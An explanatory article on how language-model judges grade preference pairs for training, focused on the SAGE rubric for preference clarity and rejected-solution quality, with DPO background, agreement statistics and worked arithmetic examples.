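# Using a Language Model to Grade Preference Clarity and Rejected-Response Quality in Preference Datasets

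## Preference pairs, language-model judges and what is being graded

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Developers use these datasets to train large language models to produce responses more like the better ones. Some researchers now use a second language model to grade how clearly the better response in each pair beats the worse one, and how coherent and developed the worse one is despite its faults. Developers can use these grades to choose which pairs a model trains on and in what order, so grading errors carry over into training.

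Each entry in the dataset is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A simple pair might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How many prime numbers are there below 100? |
| Chosen response | Lists the primes ten by ten, from 2, 3, 5, 7 up to 97, adds the counts and answers 25. |
| Rejected response | Gives the same list and the same count, then adds the number 1 as a further prime and answers 26. |

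### Where the pairs come from

People supply some of the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. Some averages rounded to 0, a tie, and the team excluded those pairs when training reward models, which rate a response's quality with a single number.

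Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have a model score responses instead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. Its developers took 271,000 prompts, collected responses from several strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000.

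In mathematics, a program can check the final answer instead. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, began with 3,000 existing pairs and removed repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers matched, which left 1,659. They then had a small reasoning model attempt 5,000 other problems and kept an attempt as a rejected response whenever its final answer was wrong. This added 2,475 pairs, for a total of 4,134. Because the program checks only the final answer, a rejected solution gets the same label whether it went wrong at the first step or the last.

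The method that takes the least work is to label each pair by which model wrote each response, without reading either one. Geng and colleagues took every chosen response from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected response from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. A model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. But the assumption fails on some prompts, and this can harm the trained model. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired responses from a stronger and a weaker model of different families. When a reward model picked the winner in each pair, only about 70% of the chosen responses came from the stronger model. They then trained a small Llama model on the same pairs, once with the reward model's labels and once with the stronger model's response always chosen. Its win rate on AlpacaEval,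 a chat benchmark, was 14.2% before training, 20.0% with the reward model's labels, and 10.3% when the stronger model always won. Huang and Goyal also found that the two source models differed consistently in style, such as in the number of emojis, and that the trained model picked up these differences. Models from the same family probably differ less in style, which may be why the method worked for Geng and colleagues.

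### What the training loss leaves out

Whatever its origin, the label usually feeds into direct preference optimization (DPO) or one of its relatives. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

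Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training began. The positive number $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that reference. The logistic function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

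The quantity $m$ is the pair's margin. It grows when training raises the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected response's. The loss falls as $m$ grows, with a slope of size $1-\sigma(m)$.

At the first training step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $m = 0$ for every pair, and all pairs have the same loss, about 0.69, and the same slope, 0.5. This is true whether the rejected response is abusive or merely contains a clumsy sentence. The slopes differ later in training. A pair at $m = 2$ has a slope of 0.12, while a pair at $m = -2$, which the model still orders wrongly, has a slope of 0.88. But this difference depends on how the model currently orders the two responses, and the formula has no term for how much better the chosen response is.

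Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's main objection to DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), is that it uses the order of the two responses but ignores the extent of the preference. A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues illustrates the consequences. Their model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1. When both responses had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1. A consistent difference of one heading was enough to push the model far beyond anything in its data, although heading count is an artificially clean feature and real pairs differ in many ways at once.

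A model can also learn too little from pairs whose responses differ only slightly. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports poor results from training on pairs with nearly equal reward-model scores, although none of the pairings tested left the model worse than its starting point. Such results have led to many remedies. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list methods that require a wider margin for strong preferences, give ambiguous pairs less weight, or train on large differences before small ones.

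Researchers disagree about which preference pairs are most useful for training. Liu and colleagues want training to focus on pairs with substantial differences between the responses, and Geng and colleagues found that the size of the difference matters most once the chosen response meets a low standard. Wu and colleagues consider obvious errors useful early in training and deceptive ones crucial later. Their method, SAGE, sorts pairs by difficulty using an LLM judge's labels for preference clarity and rejected-response quality, then trains with noise-contrastive alignment, a method related to DPO. All of these approaches need information that a preference pair alone does not contain.

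### Three ways to use a judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare responses. The criteria and scale written in the prompt are its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of judging, which a developer can use separately or together.

In single-answer, or pointwise, scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a number. This scales well, since ten responses need ten calls. Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between two responses, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. It is still the natural choice for judging one response on its own merits. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats it as particularly important for applications that need calibrated absolute judgments, such as educational feedback.

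In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 comparisons, and many evaluators double that by running each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour the response in a particular position. The verdict has the same form as a preference label, so it can go directly into a dataset for DPO.

Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to the prompt and works with either of the other forms. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairwise comparisons, with 11 open models as judges and five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. The judges agreed with the human preference in 72.3% of cases with a basic prompt and no reference, and in 79.1% with a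 reference and detailed instructions for using it. With a reference but little guidance, they reached 74.0%, about the same as with the paper's own improved prompt and no reference (73.7%). Most of the gain therefore came from combining the reference with the instructions. In mathematics, the reference is usually a correct solution. According to *RealMath-Eval*, the grader there has to assess logical validity, missing steps and partial credit, which is a different task from choosing between two open-ended replies.

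Grading a preference pair for clarity and rejected-response quality mixes these forms. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the judge sees the problem and both solutions, and the prompt identifies which solution has the correct answer. The judge compares the two solutions to assign the clarity label. It gives the quality score to the rejected solution alone, but with a correct solution in view.

### Direction, clarity and rejected-response quality

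A judge can answer three separate questions about a preference pair:

- Direction: which response is better?
- Preference clarity: how plainly is it better?
- Rejected-response quality: how coherent and developed is the worse response, taken by itself?

A plain pairwise verdict gives only the direction of a preference. On the human scale of Wang and colleagues, the sign of the rating gives the direction and its size gives the strength. But a rating of +3 could describe an excellent response paired with a decent one, or a mediocre response paired with gibberish. Separate pointwise scores for the two responses would distinguish these cases. Some authors use the gap between the scores to measure clarity, but the same gap can occur with rejected responses of very different quality, as with scores of 9 and 8 and scores of 3 and 2.

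A preference can be clear even when the rejected response is good. In the prime-number pair above, the rejected response is orderly and almost entirely right, and a judge could reasonably give it 4 out of 5 for coherence and depth. The preference is still clear, because the mistake is obvious to anyone who knows that 1 is not a prime. A preference can also be unclear when the rejected response is poor. Suppose the chosen response is just "25" and the rejected response just "24". The rejected response is low in quality because it contains no reasoning, but clarity is also low because a judge would have to count the primes to tell which answer is right.

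Both combinations occur in the labels for Wu and colleagues' 4,134 pairs. The judge marked 124 pairs as high in clarity while giving the rejected solution 4 out of 5, and 39 as low in clarity while giving it only 2. (Some rows and columns of their table differ from the printed totals by two or three pairs, too few to matter here.) These groups are small, and the two labels mostly vary together. All 946 rejected solutions with the lowest score, for example, were in pairs marked high in clarity. A second label therefore adds information mainly in the minority of pairs where the two diverge.

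"Clarity" has more than one meaning. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* rated how much better one response was than the other. Wu and colleagues ask how easily a reader could detect that the rejected solution is wrong. If a subtle error ruins the rejected solution's final answer, the preferred response could be much better even though the error is hard to detect.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

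A test of any of these labels compares a judge's labels with a person's, another judge's, or the same judge's from an earlier run. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two sets of labels match. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses this measure for direction. When a judge has scored the responses separately, the benchmark compares the scores to get a preference. It counts a predicted tie as correct only if the reference label is also a tie. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

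Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters choose between two responses, and each picks the first half of the time, then $p_e = 0.5$ and 80% raw agreement gives $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$.

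The correction is larger for clarity labels because most pairs have the same label. In Wu and colleagues' data, 73% of pairs are high in clarity, about 26% medium and 1% low. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time, so the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.50.

Weighted kappa, a variant for ordered scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their human ratings, using squared distances as the weights, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts far more than one between −1 and +1. They calculated it after removing outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements, which they say partly explains the result. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and is weaker evidence of how closely two annotators would agree on a new pair.

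## A rubric for clarity and rejected quality, step by step

Wu and colleagues published the full prompt behind SAGE's labels, a table of the results, and the rules for sorting the pairs by difficulty. Their judge is DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. SAGE uses the judge's two labels to place each of the 4,134 pairs in an easy, medium or hard pool. Training starts with mostly easy pairs and gradually adds more medium and hard ones.

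### Who wrote the solutions

Wu and colleagues kept 1,659 pairs from a dataset in *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), built to train models to reason at length about mathematics. The dataset's chosen solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and had correct final answers. The rejected solutions came from Wen and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter model, partway through its training. Some ran to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) or more.

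A much smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, wrote the other 2,475 rejected solutions. Wu and colleagues took the problems for these solutions from the *Light-R1* fine-tuning data, which Wen and colleagues had filtered to keep problems that this model often failed.

DeepScaleR probably makes different kinds of mistakes from the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the original rejected solutions, because the two are so far apart in ability. It is therefore doubtful that DeepScaleR's errors kept the added pairs similar to the original ones, as Wu and colleagues believed they would. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed DeepScaleR, report that it solved 43.1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% at the stage when it wrote the original rejected solutions. DeepScaleR wrote 60% of the rejected solutions, though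 many of these may be quite orderly, since it is good for its size and scored 87.8% on MATH-500, an easier set of problems.

Small models can also fail in ways that have little to do with mathematics. In the datasets that Geng and colleagues built from weak models, rejected responses were generally longer than chosen ones and had a less varied vocabulary. Geng and colleagues suspected that the models sometimes repeated tokens until they reached the length limit. A judge could call such a response obviously flawed without checking the mathematics. Wu and colleagues' table of labels combines both sources of rejected solutions, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

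### What the judge reads and returns

The prompt identifies the correct solution, which may make errors look more obvious to the judge than they would to a reader who had to work out which solution was right.

Its first task is to assess how distinct the two solutions are, using three levels:

| Clarity | Description in the rubric, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| High | The rejected solution is obviously flawed, and the preference is stark and easy to see. |
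| Medium | The rejected solution is plausible but has noticeable errors. |
| Low | The rejected solution is highly deceptive, resembles the chosen one and takes deep analysis to refute. |

Its second task is to rate the rejected reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and depth, even though the conclusion is wrong. Wu and colleagues wanted both labels because they think a pair's value for training depends on how plausible the error is.

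The judge returns its answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can easily read. The answer has four fields, in this order:

1. the clarity label
2. a reason
3. an analysis of the rejected solution
4. the score for the rejected solution

This order could affect the labels, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. Unless a developer turns on a separate thinking mode, which only later versions of DeepSeek-V3 have, the judge picks the clarity label before writing any explanation, so the explanation cannot improve the label. The quality score has the advantage of coming after the analysis, but it also comes after the clarity label, and a judge that has just explained why a solution is obviously flawed is less likely to give it a 4 or a 5. This order may cause some of the correlation between the two labels. Putting the reason before the clarity label would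 be an easy change, and asking for the two labels in separate calls would stop one from influencing the other.

The prompt also does not require the judge to identify the first wrong step, so the judge can return a label of High and a score of 2 with only a general remark about faulty reasoning. If the judge had to quote the mistake, a person checking the labels could immediately see whether it had found one.

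### The cost and the version of the judge

Labelling all 4,134 pairs cost about $3 and took less than 20 minutes, with many requests running in batches. Developers need to label each dataset only once, and this costs far less than each training run, which took hours on eight GPUs.

The figure works out at about 0.07 cents per pair, which is surprisingly low given the length of the solutions. DeepSeek (2024) announced a price for V3 of $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, effective from February 2025. At that rate, 0.07 cents pays for at most 2,700 input tokens, even if the judge writes nothing in reply. The instructions, the problem and both solutions would have to fit within that limit. A single rejected solution of 32,000 tokens would cost about 0.9 cents to read, or twelve times the average for a whole pair.

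Wu and colleagues may have paid a lower price, or the judge may have read shortened solutions. They mention neither in their account of the annotation. It matters which is true because reasoning models often produce a long trace, with false starts and corrections, followed by a tidy final write-up. A judge that reads only the write-up could find a solution coherent even if the trace was muddled.

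The name "DeepSeek-V3" also leaves some doubt about which model did the grading. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), developers could reach the original V3 in December 2024 under the name "deepseek-chat". The company then moved that name to a succession of newer models:

| Date of change | Model behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
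| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

*Light-R1* appeared in March 2025, so if Wu and colleagues used this name to call the judge, they probably reached a later version than the original. The versions differ considerably in mathematical ability. The March 2025 update alone raised the model's AIME score from 39.6 to 59.4, though both scores are below the 73.0 of the model that wrote the original rejected solutions. If one of these two versions did the grading, the judge was probably worse at competition mathematics than the model that wrote many of the solutions it graded, and must have relied heavily on the correct solution beside them.

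By April 2026 the name pointed to a model from the V4 family, and DeepSeek planned to retire it that July. The company released V3 openly, so researchers can still run the original model themselves. But they cannot be sure of repeating the annotation without knowing which version Wu and colleagues used.

### A worked example

The example problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The chosen solution counts 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. It then subtracts the 16 multiples of 6, which it counted twice, and gets 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

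The table below shows three wrong solutions. Each would form its own pair with the chosen solution. The solutions and their grades are invented for illustration.

| Wrong answer | Reasoning | Clarity | Score | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Notes that 100 is even and 3 is odd, multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, then subtracts 6 from 100 | High | 1 | Easy |
| 83 | Counts 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, then adds them | Medium | 3 | Medium |
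| 66 | Uses the correct method, but rounds 100/6 = 16.67 up to 17 and subtracts 17 | Low | 4 | Hard |

In the solution that reaches 94, no step follows from the one before. The solution that reaches 83 is coherent, but it counts every multiple of 6 twice. The solution that reaches 66 is nearly identical to the chosen one. Its only error is including 102, the seventeenth multiple of 6, which is out of range.

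These grades seem reasonable, but the grade for 83 could easily have been different. Anyone who has learned to subtract the overlap will spot the mistake immediately, so a judge could reasonably choose High. It could also give a score of 2, on the grounds that the solution omits the only difficult step. The choice of grade determines the pool:

- High clarity and a score of 2 put the pair in the easy pool.
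- Medium clarity and a score of 2 or 3 put it in the medium pool.
- High clarity and a score of 3 put it in the hard pool.

So the same mistake could end up in any of the three pools, depending on which of several defensible grades it gets. Wu and colleagues report 96% agreement between the judge and their own manual check, and they describe the task as well defined and free of subjective judgment. That is true of the solution that reaches 94, but much less true of the one that reaches 83.

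The solution that reaches 66 is less sensitive to the clarity label, because its score of 4 puts it in the hard pool at any level of clarity.

### How the labels become pools

Wu and colleagues put a pair in the easy pool if its clarity is High and its score is 1 or 2, and in the medium pool if its clarity is Medium and its score is 2 or 3. They describe the hard pool as the remaining pairs with low clarity or high quality, and its size shows that it contains every pair not in the other two pools. The table below gives their count and the pool for each combination of labels.

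| Clarity | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 946 (easy) | 1,728 (easy) | 221 (hard) | 124 (hard) | 2 (hard) | 3,018 |
| Medium | 0 | 572 (medium) | 474 (medium) | 11 (hard) | 0 | 1,057 |
| Low | 0 | 39 (hard) | 11 (hard) | 2 (hard) | 5 (hard) | 59 |
| Printed total | 946 | 2,339 | 706 | 139 | 7 | 4,134 |

The pools contain 2,674 easy pairs, 1,046 medium pairs and 414 hard pairs, which add up correctly to 4,134. In the table, however, the Low row adds up to 57 instead of 59, and the column for a score of 4 adds up to 137 instead of 139. The count of 2 for pairs with Low clarity and a score of 4 is probably a misprint, since changing it to 4 would fix both sums. The High row adds up to 3,021, three too many. The extra pairs must be among those with scores of 3 to 5, because the counts for scores of 1 and 2 match the size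 of the easy pool exactly.

The judge gave almost 80% of the rejected solutions a low score of 1 or 2, and only about 3.5% a 4 or 5. Wu and colleagues expected this because they think sophisticated but incorrect reasoning is rare. Another cause may be that the small model produced a large share of the rejected solutions. The judge may also have marked solutions down for their wrong answers, although its instructions were to rate the reasoning regardless of the conclusion.

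During training, SAGE changes the proportion of candidates it takes from each pool. It starts with 90% easy pairs, 10% medium and no hard ones, then moves at a steady rate to 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. Since the hard pool contains only 10% of the dataset, its pairs are over-represented by the end.

SAGE then makes a second selection, based on how the model in training currently responds to each pair. It keeps every candidate at the start and only 40% by the end. The judge's labels determine which pairs can reach this step but have no direct role in it.

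### Why most of the hard pairs have obvious errors

Most pairs in the hard pool do not contain deceptive solutions, despite what its name suggests. Of the 3,018 pairs with High clarity, 2,674 are in the easy pool. The other 344 must be in the hard pool, where they make up 83% of the 414 pairs. The judge described the rejected solution in each of these 344 pairs as obviously flawed. Only 59 hard pairs, or 14%, have Low clarity, and the remaining 11 have Medium clarity.

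This limits how many deceptive solutions the model can learn from. If SAGE took pairs evenly from within each pool, about 57% of the candidate pairs would have obvious errors even at the end of training, when the mix contains the most hard pairs. Only about 3% would have Low clarity, though Wu and colleagues call such pairs crucial for the later stages of training. The second selection could raise or lower these shares.

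Some obvious errors should arguably count as hard. A judge that has the correct answer may spot a mistake easily, while a small model in training could still be misled by the reasoning around it, for example when a long and careful solution goes wrong in its last line. This argument fits the roughly 125 High-clarity pairs with a score of 4 or 5 well.

It works less well for the roughly 220 High-clarity pairs with a score of 3, which make up more than half of the hard pool, because 3 is only the middle of the scale. The rules are also inconsistent at this score. They put a pair in the hard pool if the judge finds the error obvious and in the medium pool if it finds the error less obvious, so an error that is harder to spot gets the pair an easier classification.

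Developers could fix this by moving the High-clarity pairs with a score of 3 into the medium pool. The hard pool would then contain just under 200 pairs, about 30% of them with Low clarity. Developers could also put the Low-clarity pairs in a separate pool, but 59 pairs are very few to sample repeatedly over a training run.

Wu and colleagues argue that the choice of judge is not critical, because its labels only sort the pairs and are not themselves what the model learns. They say human labels or simple rules based on response length or error type would produce a functionally equivalent system, but they report no experiment that replaces the judge. If a rule based on length would work as well, the details of the rubric matter little, and so does the claim that the labels measure how plausible an error is.

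### Two questions in one clarity label

The clarity scale combines how much the two solutions resemble each other with how hard the error is to find, though one doesn't determine the other. The instructions introduce the task as judging how distinct the solutions are, but they describe High and Medium mainly by how noticeable the flaws are. Low requires both a close resemblance and a hidden error.

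The two questions often have the same answer. For example, the solution that reaches 94 is plainly wrong and looks nothing like the chosen solution, while the one that reaches 66 looks very much like the chosen solution and has an error that is easy to miss.

But a solution can take a different approach and still contain a mistake that is hard to spot. Suppose a rejected solution counts the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, then subtracts that count from 100. Every block of six consecutive integers contains two such numbers, such as 1 and 5 in the block from 1 to 6. There are 16 complete blocks up to 96, which gives 32 numbers, and 100 − 32 = 68. The method is elegant and almost correct, but it ignores the four integers after 96. One of them, 97, is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so the correct count is 33 and the answer is 67.

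A judge that focuses on distinctness would label this pair High, because the two solutions share almost no lines, while one that focuses on the error would label it Low or Medium. With a score of 4, the pair would go into the hard pool whichever label it got, but with a score of 2, it could go into any of the three pools.

In the opposite case, the rejected solution is almost identical to the chosen one but has an obvious error, like the earlier solution that lists all 25 primes below 100 and then adds 1. None of the three levels describes this case.

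| Wrong solution | Resembles the chosen solution | Error is hard to find | Likely clarity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94, from unrelated steps | No | No | High |
| 66, from rounding up | Yes | Fairly | Low |
| 68, from ignoring the last four integers | No | Yes | Depends on which question the judge answers |
| 26 primes, from counting 1 | Yes | No | Depends on which question the judge answers |

The solution that reaches 66 is deceptive when read alone, but the error stands out to a judge that can compare it line by line with the chosen solution, because one says 16 where the other says 17. A close resemblance can therefore make an error easier to find, although the rubric treats resemblance as a sign of difficulty.

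The published counts suggest that the judge may not always have applied the Low label as intended. Wu and colleagues describe Low-clarity solutions as following a sophisticated but flawed line of reasoning, which should earn a high score for coherence and depth. Yet the average score is about 2.5 for both Low-clarity and Medium-clarity pairs, and two thirds of the Low-clarity solutions received only a 2. The judge may sometimes have chosen Low because the two solutions looked alike, even when the rejected one was shallow, or the scores may be too severe.

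SAGE is meant to sort pairs by how plausible their errors are, so it mainly needs an answer to the question about finding the error. The rubric could include only that question, or it could also record the resemblance in a separate field, which would let researchers test which of the two properties matters for training.

### Five scores without descriptions

The rubric describes each level of clarity, but it doesn't describe any of the quality scores from 1 to 5. It lists only two qualities to consider, coherence and depth, and these can conflict. The solution that reaches 83 is coherent but shallow, while a long reasoning trace that tries five methods and contradicts itself twice has depth but little coherence. The judge must combine the two qualities into one score without guidance on how to weight them.

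Guidelines for human annotators are often more specific. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators choose "slightly better" when the differences in clarity and formatting are minor, "better" when, for example, one response is clearly worse but still appropriate, and "much better" when one response follows all the instructions and the other does not. An annotator unsure between two levels can reread these descriptions.

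SAGE could not copy those descriptions directly, because they measure how much better one response is than the other. In the worked example, the preferred response would probably be rated "much better" than each of the three wrong answers, since they all get the count wrong. But SAGE's scale could have similar descriptions. For example, a 3 could mean that the approach is sound but omits a necessary step, and a 4 could mean that the solution would be correct without one small slip. Under those definitions, the solution that reaches 83 would get a 3 and the one that reaches 66 would get a 4, with much less room for interpretation.

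The line between scores of 2 and 3 most needs a description, because it separates the easy pool from the hard pool for every pair with High clarity. Of these pairs, 1,728 have a score of 2. If a slightly more generous judge gave one in ten of them a 3, about 173 pairs would move to the hard pool. That pool would grow by more than 40%, and all of the new pairs would have errors that the original judge considered obvious. For pairs with Medium clarity, the same change of score would make no difference.

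The rubric also gives the judge no way to report that the rejected solution might be correct. A program checks the final answers, and such checks can fail. While preparing data for a later stage of training, Wen and colleagues found that more than half of the problems their model never solved had a reference answer that was wrong or in a form the program could not verify. The risk is smaller for SAGE's pairs because DeepSeek-R1 had already reached the reference answer in each of them, but the program could still reject a correct solution that expresses its answer in an unusual way.

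A judge that finds no error in such a solution must still grade it as incorrect. The most natural labels would be low clarity and a score of 5, and SAGE would then place the pair in the hard pool and train the model to avoid a correct solution. Five of the 4,134 pairs have these labels. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark a pair as having no valid response, and an equivalent option for SAGE's judge would be "no error found".

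## Other ways to grade the gap and the rejected response

SAGE gives its judge both solutions together and marks which one is correct. The judge returns a clarity label and a score for the rejected reasoning. Other methods range from a single subtraction to ten judge calls per pair. They also differ in whether the judge's output can contradict the existing preference label.

### Subtracting one score from the other

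*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) defines clarity as the absolute size of the score gap:

$$\text{clarity} = |s_1 - s_2|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two responses. The result is zero for a tie, and its maximum depends on the scoring scale.

This method needs no further judging if a dataset already contains scores. UltraFeedback, for example, is a large collection of instructions, each with several scored responses. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. If the four scores are 9, 8, 6 and 3, the chosen response is the 9, and the clarity is 1, 3 or 6, depending on the pick. A developer who wanted clearer pairs could always use the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

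The absolute value does not show the direction of the gap. If people preferred a response that a model scored 4 over one it scored 7, the clarity is 3, the same as if the scores were reversed. A signed gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, would be −3, and the developer could use it to spot a possible labelling error.

The gap also depends on the quality of the rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rejected response that scores 4 can be at most one point behind the chosen one. A developer who keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 2 therefore removes every rejected response that scored above 3, including the coherent but wrong solutions that Wu and colleagues value most for late training. For example, if the earlier solution that counts 1 as a prime scores 4 and the correct solution scores 5, the filter removes the pair because the gap is only 1, even though the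 mistake is obvious.

### Five ratings for each reasoning trace

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts scores, but uses five separate ratings instead of one overall score. Its judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b, reads a mathematics problem and one reasoning trace, the written steps a model produces before its final answer. The prompt doesn't include the other trace in the pair or indicate whether this one is chosen or rejected.

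| Dimension | Success criteria, paraphrased | Reasons to deduct points |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Identifies the problem's constants, variables and constraints correctly and invents nothing | Invented data, ignored constraints |
| Strategy | Takes an approach that suits the problem and follows a coherent sequence | Wrong or inefficient theorem, circular logic |
| Step coherence | Makes valid transitions, with each step following from the one before | Unjustified leaps, unexplained numbers, invalid transformations |
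| Computational precision | Has no errors in arithmetic, simplification or symbolic expansion | Arithmetic errors, sign errors, typos |
| Signal-to-noise | Consists mostly of informative steps, with little commentary or repetition | Excessive commentary, digressions, circular work |

The judge rates each dimension from 1 to 5. A 5 means the trace meets all the criteria, with no reason to deduct points. A 3 means it mostly meets them but has one significant fault, and a 1 means it fails entirely. Scores of 2 and 4 have no description, but the judge still gets more guidance than SAGE's judge does for its quality score.

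For each rating, the judge writes a one-sentence justification and lists the faults it found, so a person checking the ratings has something specific to look for. The score comes before the justification, as SAGE's clarity label does. The order matters less here because GPT-OSS-120b reasons before it writes its answer.

Lee and colleagues' prompt forbids the judge to provide its own solution. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark whose judging prompt He and colleagues reproduce, instead requires the judge to write its own answer before assessing the others. Forbidding a solution keeps the judge focused on the trace, but a judge that hasn't solved the problem may accept a plausible wrong step. The judge, GPT-OSS-120b, could still work out a solution during its private reasoning.

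Lee and colleagues ran the judge five times on each trace and averaged the scores. They subtracted the rejected trace's average from the chosen trace's average, which gave five score gaps per pair.

In a test of these gaps, every rejected trace came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the chosen traces came from six more capable models. A pair's label depended only on which model wrote each trace. The table shows the average gap on each dimension.

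| Source of chosen traces | Step coherence | Factuality | Computational precision | Strategy | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

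The step-coherence gap grows from 0.96 to 2.08 as the chosen model improves, but the gaps for the last three models are almost equal. Those models may be similarly coherent, or their traces may score so close to the maximum of 5 that the scale can't separate them. Lee and colleagues published the gaps without the underlying scores, so we can't tell which from the table. Since no chosen trace can score above 5, a gap of 2.08 means that the rejected traces, which came from s1-3B, averaged at most 2.92 for step coherence.

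The gaps broadly follow the models' mathematical ability, which is some evidence that the ratings measure reasoning. But a judge that gave higher marks to traces with correct answers would produce much the same pattern. The signal-to-noise column is more informative, because Nemotron-4B has a smaller gap than s1-14B there but larger gaps on the other four dimensions. This suggests that the judge can recognise sound reasoning and still mark it down for wordiness.

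### Are strategy and step coherence separate qualities?

Lee and colleagues also ranked the 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces by the gap on each dimension. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest strategy gaps, 87.1% were also among the 1,000 with the largest step-coherence gaps. For factuality and signal-to-noise, the overlap was 28.1%. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 6%, so even those two dimensions are related.

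Lee and colleagues found that the overlaps grow as the selected sets get larger. Some of this growth is expected by chance, since two random selections of 5,000 pairs from the same 16,500 would share about 30% of their pairs.

One explanation for the 87.1% is that the two faults occur together. A small model with no workable plan is likely to write steps that don't follow from one another.

The rubric may also contribute, because a single mistake can lower both ratings. For example, the earlier solution reaches 83 by adding the count of multiples of 2 to the count of multiples of 3. The judge could reasonably deduct points for strategy, because the method is wrong, for step coherence, because the total doesn't follow from the two counts, or for both.

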